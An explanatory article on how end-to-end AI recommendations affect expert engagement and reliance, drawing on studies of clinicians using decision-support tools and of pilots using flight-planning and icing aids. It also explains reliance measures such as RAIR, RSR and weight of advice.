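# How end-to-end AI recommendations affect engagement and reliance in medicine and other expert work

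## What an end-to-end recommendation is and which steps it leaves out

AI decision support is software that helps a professional decide about a case, such as which disease a patient has, which treatment to start, or which airport an aircraft in trouble should head for. In the usual design, the system takes in the data of the case and returns a finished answer, which the professional accepts or overrules. Researchers who study how people work with computers call this answer an end-to-end recommendation. Some of them think the design itself causes harm by taking experts out of the work of deciding, which makes them search less, think less and follow advice they should have rejected.

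A doctor sees a patient with a fever and a racing pulse. The cause could be sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, or something much milder. The doctor examines the patient, reads the chart, thinks of two or three explanations and orders blood tests to tell them apart. The doctor then decides whether to start strong antibiotics before the results arrive, since waiting is risky if the patient has sepsis and the drugs carry their own risks if the patient doesn't. A tool that reads the electronic record might display a sepsis risk of 70%, or the words "start antibiotics". That is relevant to the treatment decision, but the doctor still doesn't know what else could explain the fever or which test would settle the question.

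Hundreds of US hospitals adopted one such tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that a later outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot work out these error rates at the bedside. Whether anyone catches a particular mistake therefore depends on how much of the case doctors still work through themselves.

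### Four stages that a machine can take over

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, divided automation into four stages modelled on how people process information.

| Stage | What the machine does | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects data or makes them easier to read | Software that removes noise from an MRI scan |
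| Analysing information | Derives new information from raw data | A program that measures the volume of brain structures on a scan |
| Selecting a decision | Picks an answer | A program that reports an abnormal heart rhythm, or a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, naming a diagnosis |
| Acting | Carries the decision out | An implanted defibrillator that detects a dangerous rhythm and delivers a shock |

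*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review from May 2026, still applies the scheme to checking a new patient's drugs. Listing what the patient takes is acquisition, spotting discrepancies is analysis, and resolving them is decision selection.

A sepsis tool that shows only a risk score provides analysis, because the score is new information. If the hospital sets a threshold and the tool raises an alarm above it, the tool has selected a decision, even though the underlying model is the same. A recommendation is end-to-end when the machine has also acquired and analysed the information and the user sees only the result.

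Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, make the same point using a model of decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The AI observes and orients, and the person serves mainly as a safety check at the end. They argue that adding an explanation afterwards doesn't restore the missing steps, because the person has observed nothing and has to work backwards from the suggestion. They tested a remedy in an online experiment with two phases of 90 participants each, in which people decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some participants first saw the satellite positions, the weather and the entry angle, while others began with the computer's proposed trajectory. Those who saw the background first made better judgements and were better at telling when the computer would be wrong. Because every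 participant gave a judgement before seeing the computer's verdict, the experiment shows the effect of missing context but doesn't test the effect of seeing an answer early.

The four stages also don't distinguish answers by how much work they leave to the user. A mark on a mammogram and a written diagnosis from an LLM both count as decision selection. A radiologist can check the mark by looking at the spot, but Sánchez points out that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez offers this as a possible but untested explanation for why the randomised trials in that review found gains from AI in breast screening and colonoscopy but none in the single trial of open-ended diagnosis.

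### Reasoning forward, reasoning backward, and relying too much or too little

Decision support is recommendation-centric when it mainly gives end-to-end recommendations. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) contrast it with process-oriented support, which helps with the steps leading up to a decision, such as gathering, highlighting or testing information. For the feverish patient, a process-oriented tool might suggest the lab tests that would most reduce the doctor's uncertainty. Researchers proposed this redesign after talking to sepsis clinicians. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of support in an experiment with professional pilots. A process-oriented tool can still give a recommendation, which they would place towards the end of the process, where it can confirm or challenge an idea the user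 already has.

The two designs encourage different directions of reasoning. In forward reasoning, the doctor works from the facts towards a decision. For example, fever, a fast pulse and recent surgery might suggest an infected wound. In backward reasoning, the doctor starts from a proposed decision and checks whether the facts fit it, as doctors do whenever a colleague hands over a patient who already has a diagnosis. Because fever and a fast pulse fit several conditions besides sepsis, a doctor who asks only whether the facts fit a diagnosis of sepsis will often find that they do, even if the diagnosis is wrong. Cognitive engagement is the mental effort a person puts into the case and into the information the AI supplies. It is separate from the direction of reasoning, since a person can reason in either direction with great effort or very little.

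Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. A doctor overrelies if she was about to order a blood culture but sees a low risk score and sends home a patient who has sepsis. A doctor who would have missed the sepsis without the tool, and also misses it with the tool, has made a mistake but has not overrelied. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice when following it would have been better, as when a doctor dismisses a correct alarm because the last five were false. Both are forms of inappropriate reliance. Measuring either one requires knowing what the person would have decided alone, so two common measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, start from the person's answer before the advice.

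### From control rooms and cockpits to the clinic

The worry predates machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates whatever a machine can do and leaves them an arbitrary set of tasks to which the designer may have given little thought. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

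Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to this. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. A worse problem arises when a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator must then judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because the operator's own judgement is the weaker of the two.

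Taking over is no easier. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring has no such feel, and has to act on very little information when something goes wrong. Skills also fade without use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually, skills that later generations of operators would lack. Bainbridge also criticized using computers just to give advice, because an operator following advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions alone, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

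Not all of this applies to a hospital. A chemical process can get out of control in seconds, whereas a doctor often has time to go back to the chart. Doctors may also know things that the tool does not, for instance from talking to the patient, and can check its answer against them. Bainbridge also thought that computer help was sometimes useful, and cited a study in which an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulator, although manual control was better in a simple task.

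In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who were studying automated aids in cockpits, named part of this problem automation bias. *Automation Bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, uses the term for errors people make when they treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, when they rely on a cue instead of searching for and weighing information themselves. These errors are of two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when no sepsis alarm sounds and the doctor overlooks the patient's falling blood pressure. In a commission error, a person does something wrong because the system advised it, as when a doctor treats for sepsis because of an alarm even though the chart points to a failing heart.

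*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on part of this work, describes a direct test. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

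Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without any aid missed 0.18 of the same six. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never did. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when the true figure was 94%. Still, the aid improved performance overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 without it. The task was also very different from diagnosis, because students could catch the aid's mistakes by glancing at a gauge that was always right, and doctors seldom have such an instrument.

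### Why machine learning made the finished answer the default

Machine learning made this kind of automation easy to build for decisions that were once hard to automate. A developer collects past cases, each with its data x (vital signs, lab values, scans) and a known outcome y (sepsis or no sepsis), then fits a function f so that f(x) is as close to y as possible across those cases. For a new patient, the model turns x into a predicted outcome in one step. This procedure doesn't require an intermediate hypothesis. It also doesn't require a doctor to use the model, because the developer can measure accuracy by comparing predictions with outcomes in old records.

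A tool that suggests the next blood test is harder to build. Old records contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered, so they are a poor guide to what another test would have shown. The developer also has to ask doctors where they get stuck. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers have neglected the alternatives more because end-to-end tools are technically convenient than because of any view about what users need. LLMs make end-to-end recommendations even easier to produce, since a doctor can paste in a case history and get back a diagnosis with reasons. Zhang and Reicherts see the same pattern in generative AI generally, where the system produces a whole solution and the user then edits it.

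Turning a decision into one prediction also requires someone to choose what the model predicts, and users may never learn about that choice. Sánchez recounts an audit of a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the program selected too few Black patients. In a simulation that replaced spending with a direct measure of illness, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program had predicted spending accurately, and a doctor who saw only a single score could not have noticed the problem.

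### The causal claim, link by link

Zhang and Reicherts draw three complaints about end-to-end recommendations from their own research. Overreliance grew as people kept using a system, even in short sessions spread over a longer period. People often relied on the AI sensibly in easy decisions but far too much in difficult ones, where they most needed help. And pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly but did not want to review everything it recommended either. An end-to-end recommendation gives them only those two options, and the review takes longer as the decision gets more complex. Bainbridge had cited a similar finding from a 1980 study, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Zhang and Reicherts make their complaints in a position paper, as advocates of process-oriented support.

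Zhang and colleagues put the causal claim more bluntly. Recommendation-centric support "removes users from the decision-making process", they write, and pushes them into backward reasoning, which lowers their engagement and so leads to inappropriate reliance. Adding the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared gives a chain that starts when a doctor sees a finished answer:

1. The doctor searches less, opening fewer results and thinking of fewer alternatives. To test this, an experimenter compares what people look at and which options they list, with the answer on the screen and without it.
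2. The doctor's judgement moves towards the answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, a pull towards a value or answer that one has seen beforehand. It should appear when people judge the same case after seeing different answers.
3. The doctor puts less effort into checking. Time, clicks and eye movements give some indication, although a person can stare at a chart without thinking about it.
4. The doctor follows wrong advice. An experimenter has to plant errors, and also needs to know how often people get those cases wrong unaided.
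5. After months or years of this, the doctor has lost skill. Only a test without the tool can show that, and it needs a comparison with the doctor's earlier performance or with doctors who never had the tool.

Evidence for one link does not establish the next. A doctor who searches less because a tool is nearly always right may be making sensible use of limited time. A doctor can also check conscientiously and still follow bad advice, without knowing enough to see what is wrong with it. Zhang and Reicherts suggest that this happens in difficult decisions, and if they are right, getting people to try harder will not help much. Skitka likewise distinguished two routes to a commission error. Some people may never look at the other instruments, and reduced search could explain only their errors. Others look, see the contradiction and believe the machine anyway.

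Skill could fade even if all the advice is correct, because following correct advice gives no practice either. Sánchez therefore grades the medical evidence for each claim about these harms separately and does not combine it into one estimate. Sánchez uses "signal" for a result from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations open, and gives this grade to the findings that doctors follow wrong suggestions, that they overlook what the system failed to flag, and that they detect less on their own after a period with AI.

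## How reliance and engagement are measured

People's answers when asked whether they rely on an AI too much are a weak guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying on the system agreed with its advice more often, but their self-ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. People can also distrust a system and still follow it, for instance because they have no time to do anything else.

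Most researchers measure reliance through behaviour. The agreement fraction is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's answer. The switch fraction is the share in which people change their first answer after seeing the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found each of these measures in eight of them. The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decisions, used in 16 studies.

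### Why agreement and accuracy can mislead

A doctor who agrees with a tool may have reached the same answer alone. Even if the tool did sway her, the rate of agreement doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters with an example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right seven times. Suppose a doctor follows the AI in seven of the ten cases, an agreement rate of 70%. If she follows its seven correct answers and overrules its three mistakes, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she follows all three mistakes and overrules three of its correct answers, only four are correct.

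Accuracy has a similar problem, because it can rise by the same amount whether people get better or worse at spotting bad advice. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half of this AI's advice without being able to tell good advice from bad, and who get half their decisions right. One redesign leads them to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, including all the bad advice. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

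People can become more accurate just by following an AI's advice more often, without thinking about the cases at all. If an AI is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, and people follow a share *f* of its advice at random, they can expect to be right in *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*) of cases. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following 70% of the advice gives 58% accuracy and following all of it gives 70%. Scores that combine how often people follow correct advice with how often they overrule wrong advice can rise in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by two to four percentage points, but there was no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

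### Four formulas and the first answer

| Measure | Formula | Needs a first answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | Cases in which the person followed wrong advice ÷ all cases with wrong advice | No |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Cases with first answer wrong, AI right and final answer right ÷ all cases with first answer wrong and AI right | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Cases with first answer right, AI wrong and final answer right ÷ all cases with first answer right and AI wrong | Yes |
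| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate) | Yes |

The overreliance rate is easy to compute, but it includes people who would have been wrong without the advice and so did not overrely. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures to avoid this, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). For both, a participant answers alone, sees the advice and answers again. The researchers leave out cases in which the first answer matches the advice, because if the participant then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

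RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They should be read together because one can rise at the expense of the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, as one would expect if the examples simply made them follow more of the AI's advice.

Weight of advice measures reliance when the judgment is a numerical estimate. It is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the AI's. If a doctor puts the risk of sepsis at 20%, sees an AI prediction of 70% and moves to 45%, the weight is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The measure doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate, and it is undefined if her first estimate equals the AI's.

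Asking people for a first answer makes them think about the case before they see the advice, which is a standard form of cognitive forcing. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may anchor on their own first guess. Both effects should make people follow the AI less than they would in a clinic where the recommendation appears straight away. Yet 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this procedure. So the best measures of overreliance come mostly from experiments that partly remove its suspected cause, which is people not thinking through the case themselves.

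A researcher can avoid this by randomly assigning people to work with or without the AI. Comparing the groups shows how many extra errors wrong advice causes on average, but not which people it misled. Tejeda and colleagues instead used a statistical model that infers how people rely on advice without asking them for a first answer. They checked it on a task in which people classified everyday images.

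### CORA, a worked example from dermatology

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) used RAIR and RSR to measure physicians' reliance on an assistant called CORA. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, then uses an LLM to pick an answer and cite the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and rated whether each cited passage supported that answer. They could then keep or change their choice. The researchers planted no errors in CORA's answers.

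Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. Over 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. The published figures are enough to work out the rest:

| First answer | CORA | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
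| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

RAIR is 110 ÷ 171, or 64.3%, and RSR is 31 ÷ 48, or 64.6%. Physicians who followed CORA blindly would have had a RAIR near 100% and an RSR near zero, so these physicians used some judgement.

Of the 23 correct answers that physicians changed to wrong ones, only 17 came from wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer, so the change wasn't overreliance. It may have been a slip or a misreading of a passage.

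The table also shows how much the plain overreliance rate can overstate the AI's influence. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician's final answer was wrong in 61 of those. If all 61 answers matched CORA's, the overreliance rate would be 66%. But in 44 of the 61, the physician was already wrong before seeing CORA's answer. When physicians were right at first, they switched to a wrong answer 35% of the time.

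Underreliance led to more wrong final answers than overreliance. In 61 other decisions, the physician started with a wrong answer and kept it even though CORA was right, compared with 17 in which the physician gave up a right answer because CORA was wrong. The two failures were about equally likely when each was possible, but underreliance had more opportunities to occur because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. CORA's own answers were correct in 87.5% of the 736 decisions. The physicians did better with CORA than alone but worse than CORA by itself, so they fell short of complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together outperform either one alone.

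Chanda and colleagues then split the decisions by whether the physician had judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer. RAIR was 77% (93 of 121) with perceived support and 34% (17 of 50) without it. RSR was lower with perceived support, at 35% (8 of 23), than without it, at 92% (23 of 25). Physicians gave up 17 right answers for wrong advice, and in 15 of those cases they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

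These results do not establish that the citations misled physicians, because perceived support was not assigned at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have read the passages more generously, although they were instructed to keep the two judgements separate. The RSR of 35% is also based on small numbers, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or are merely on the same topic.

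The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so reconsidering could account for some of the improvement. The last row of the table is weak evidence against this. If reconsidering alone fixed many errors, we would expect at least a few corrections among the 44 decisions in which CORA was also wrong, but there were none. However, those questions may have been unusually hard, and CORA's wrong answers may have discouraged participants from reconsidering their own.

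### Following too often, or following in the wrong cases

A low RSR can mean that people follow the AI too often overall, or that they follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the same case, first answer and advice, knows how often each source is right in cases of that kind, and always chooses the one more likely to be right.

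Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and exactly one of them is right each time. Sixty patients have textbook symptoms, and the AI is right for 50 of them. The other 40 have unusual histories, and the AI is right for only 10. Always following the AI gives 60 correct decisions and never following it gives 40, so the baseline is the higher number, 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI for the textbook patients and the doctor for the rest, which gives 50 + 30 = 80 correct decisions.

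Now suppose the real doctor follows the AI for 80 patients and gets 64 decisions right. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it that often would do so for all 60 textbook patients and 20 of the others, and could expect 50 + 5 + 15 = 70 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues divide the doctor's shortfall into two parts, each as a fraction of the 20 decisions between the baseline and the ideal:

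- Reliance loss, from following too often or too seldom, is (80 − 70) ÷ 20 = 0.5.
- Discrimination loss, from following in the wrong cases, is (70 − 64) ÷ 20 = 0.3.

Reliance loss and discrimination loss have different remedies. Telling a doctor how accurate the AI is might reduce the reliance loss, but reducing the discrimination loss requires helping her recognise the unusual patients. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI's advice more often than was ideal, but nearly all of their loss came from accepting it on the wrong questions.

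The method's weak point is that it requires an estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker could do. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated every observation as unique, which gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight and may make real people look worse at discriminating than they are. Their conclusions held when they used a coarser, more cautious estimate.

RAIR and RSR also have the problem of judging reliance in hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which judges people by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which judges them by whether following it was a sensible policy. If an AI's errors are random, people can't spot them, so their best policy is to follow either the AI or their own judgment, whichever is right more often. Schemmer and colleagues accept that this makes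 perfect scores unattainable.

The CORA figures show how far the two ways of grading can diverge. In 144 decisions, the physician saw a supporting citation and either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at the start. CORA was right in 121 of them. If the physicians had always followed CORA, they would have got those 121 right with an RSR of zero, but they actually got 101 right. In 15 of the decisions, the physician gave up a correct answer. This is overreliance when graded by outcome, but a reasonable choice when graded by strategy, unless a careful reader could have seen that the cited passage did not establish CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues suspect that this was often possible, since a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

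### Signs of mental effort

These formulas don't measure cognitive engagement, since a doctor can reject bad advice out of stubbornness. Researchers therefore look for outward signs of effort, but these are all ambiguous. A doctor may take a long time to decide because they are checking carefully or because the screen is confusing, and an experienced doctor may check quickly. Eye tracking shows where a doctor looks, but not whether they are thinking about what they see.

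Researchers can also count the results or sources that a person opens, but a person can open a source without judging it well. In the CORA study, every physician had to rate every citation, so all of them had at least dealt with the evidence before those 15 correct answers were lost. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues, 2024) used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to gauge mental workload. But workload can rise for reasons other than checking the advice, such as a hard case.

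Researchers can also measure engagement by testing people later without the AI, since people who thought about the advice should have learned something from it. Gajos and Mamykina did this in a learning experiment. The method works less well for experts, who may think hard about a case and learn nothing because they already knew the material.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tried to detect overreliance from interaction logs. They had 77 people rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen with an LLM whose answers contained planted errors, such as wrong admission prices. A browser extension recorded scrolling, clicking, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers grouped similar stretches of activity and checked which groups were associated with participants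 keeping the errors.

In trip planning, people who overrelied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who relied less copied and pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the ranking task, people who overrelied went back to the LLM for each item, while others read its answer once and then finished the task themselves. Those who relied less also tended to read the task before turning to the LLM. When summarizing articles, they made small, precise edits instead of moving large blocks of text.

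The fifth pattern gives the most reason to doubt that effort is a safeguard. Nine people paused for a long time over the ranking task, questioned the LLM about its answer and then accepted it. Long pauses and follow-up questions in the logs would normally count as engagement, but Liu and colleagues had instructed the LLM to defend its errors, so questioning it could not expose them. The other patterns have innocent explanations too. Participants had 15 minutes per task, so fast copying may have been a way to finish on time.

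Conversation also makes reliance harder to define. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, ask whether a user who accepts an LLM's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. RAIR and RSR do not cover this case. Chanda and colleagues avoided the problem by having CORA choose one option from a list, but doctors who discuss a case with an LLM over several messages may have no separate first answer to record. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking source clicks, follow-up questions and confidence alongside reliance, and judging whether users achieved their goals.

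### Errors that researchers plant

Good AI systems make few mistakes, so overreliance is hard to study. CORA's natural errors yielded only 48 decisions, out of 736, that could count towards RSR. Many researchers therefore plant errors or select cases that the AI got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with a program that was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but they chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, which is no better than guessing whether a review is genuine or fake.

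Rates of overreliance from experiments like this don't apply to a tool that is wrong once in eight cases, let alone once in a hundred, because people adjust to how good an AI seems. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a less skilled one. A high rate of planted errors could therefore make people more suspicious than they would be at work. It also distorts comparisons with the AI alone. Participants in the hotel experiment got 54% to 56% of their final answers right. That was better than the selected advice, which was right 50% of the time, but far worse than the program did on ordinary reviews.

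The participants and AI systems in these experiments also often differ from those in real expert work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and seven simulated the AI.

Planted errors may also fall on different cases from a real tool's errors. CORA was wrong more often on questions that physicians also found hard. It erred in 20% of the decisions in which the physician's first answer was wrong (44 of 215), compared with 9% of those in which the physician's first answer was right (48 of 521). Planting errors without regard to difficulty therefore gives people more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one than they would have with a real tool that is wrong equally often.

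## How a ready answer narrows the search for options

Airlines in Germany and other European countries train pilots to work through an emergency in a fixed order known as FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, a pause for thought, then decision, execution and check. A tablet that displays "divert to Hanover" as soon as something goes wrong gives the crew an answer before they have gathered the facts or thought of any options. They may then look for a reason not to go to Hanover and, if they find none, go there without comparing it with Berlin. They are also likely to look for that reason in what the tablet displays, so a factor missing from its model, such as the number of other aircraft heading for Hanover, may not occur to them.

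Experts working without a computer don't always compare many options either. *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known model of expert judgement, recognition-primed decision, in which an expert thinks of one option that seems to suit the situation, imagines how it would play out, and moves on to another only if something looks wrong. If the model is right, checking a single option is normal, and a recommendation mainly changes where that option comes from. A pilot's own first idea draws on whatever the pilot has noticed, while a recommended airport reflects only what the developers included.

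Pilots can also settle on a bad option without a recommendation. On Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear did not fully retract, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain tried to reach Vienna instead of landing at nearby Zagreb, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. An experiment can therefore show that recommendations narrow the search only if it has a comparison group that works without them.

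### Storms on the route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, made such a comparison with 30 airline pilots, who had to find a way around bad weather on four simulated flights across the United States. The planning tool showed current and forecast weather on a map and calculated the time and fuel for any route. It came in three versions, and ten pilots used each:

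- With the sketching version, pilots drew every route themselves, one waypoint at a time.
- With the on-request version, they could also ask the computer for the shortest route that kept turbulence and rain below limits they set.
- With the automatic version, they had both of these tools, but the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group did what the left-hand column describes.

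| Flight and behaviour | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook: took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Portland to Northbrook: worked out routes both north and south of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Oakland to Joliet: took the faster northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet: worked out routes on both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: took the risky eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
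| Cheyenne to San Antonio: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

On the flight from Portland, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of the ten who sketched their own route left a wider margin than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues traced this to a single waypoint, where pilots sketching a route had to zoom in and choose between turning towards the destination and continuing north of the storm. Zoomed in, they could see that turning would take the aircraft close to the forecast storm, and they began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who had a route from the computer looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

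The three groups opened much the same weather displays on this flight, so counting the displays would have missed most of the difference between them. The pilots who sketched saw the same forecast as the others but were more likely to ask whether they could rely on it.

None of the routes that pilots chose from Portland was bad. The flight from Cheyenne was a harder test because the computer first suggested a poor route, east between two severe thunderstorms that could easily grow together. The computer had treated the forecast as certain, so it calculated that the path would be clear. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version accepted this route, compared with one of the ten who sketched routes.

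These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least as large as four against one in the expected direction would still arise about 15% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.15).

The pilots with the automatic version also searched more widely on this flight than the others did. Nine of them worked out routes in more than one direction, though they had less to do because the computer had supplied one of the routes. Several then drew the safer western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of it, and rejected it for that reason alone. They had no third idea, so they went back to the computer's suggestion without checking it as carefully. One pilot said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. These pilots still looked for alternatives, but the ready answer gave them something to fall back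 on when an alternative had a flaw.

Layton and colleagues therefore objected to explaining such results as "overreliance", which they called a shallow label. Pilots who had generated and compared alternatives were not following the computer blindly, and the label doesn't help a designer identify which feature of the tool misled them.

Some pilots who sketched their routes without suggestions also chose poorly. On the flight from Oakland, four of them went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the four had never looked at the winds. On the flight from Cheyenne, one went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another picked each leg by looking only at the next waypoint and ended up on the same risky route that the computer suggested to others. On the fourth flight, which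 had few sensible routes, the three groups chose similarly.

As a remedy, Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They did not test this, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, added 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's own evaluation affects how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. So when airlines keep a human in charge to catch bad suggestions, a suggestion may already have changed that person's view of the problem.

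### Reporting the ice or telling the pilot what to do

A computer can diagnose a problem without recommending what to do about it. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared the two approaches for ice on an aircraft. Ice can build up on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, and the right response depends on where it is. A status display showed pilots where the ice was, and a command display showed them how to respond. A baseline group had neither display.

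*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a study in which 27 commercial pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches involved ice on the wings, eight ice on the tailplane, and four no ice. Some pilots had a display, which gave correct information 70% of the time. Pilots without a display stalled the aircraft 30% of the time. Those with one stalled 18% of the time when its information was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong.

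At these rates, pilots using a display that was right 70% of the time would stall about 39% of the time overall (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than with no display. The displays would have had to be right about 83% of the time to break even. This assumes that pilots would respond the same way to a more reliable display, but they might well trust it more and check it less.

The stall rates combine the two kinds of display. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm when it came as a command, and also when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. That fits the idea that a finished answer is more dangerous than a partial one, since a pilot given a command skips the step from diagnosis to action, where they might notice a mistake. But pilots with a wrong status display, who had to choose the response themselves, also did worse than those with no display. Stall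 counts also don't show whether a pilot considered any other response, so this experiment is better evidence about the harm wrong answers do than about how they narrow the search.

Command displays may still be the better choice when there is almost no time to act. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a pilot who is about to stall may be better off with an immediate instruction, even if it is sometimes wrong. They favour status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

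### Four versions of a diversion tool

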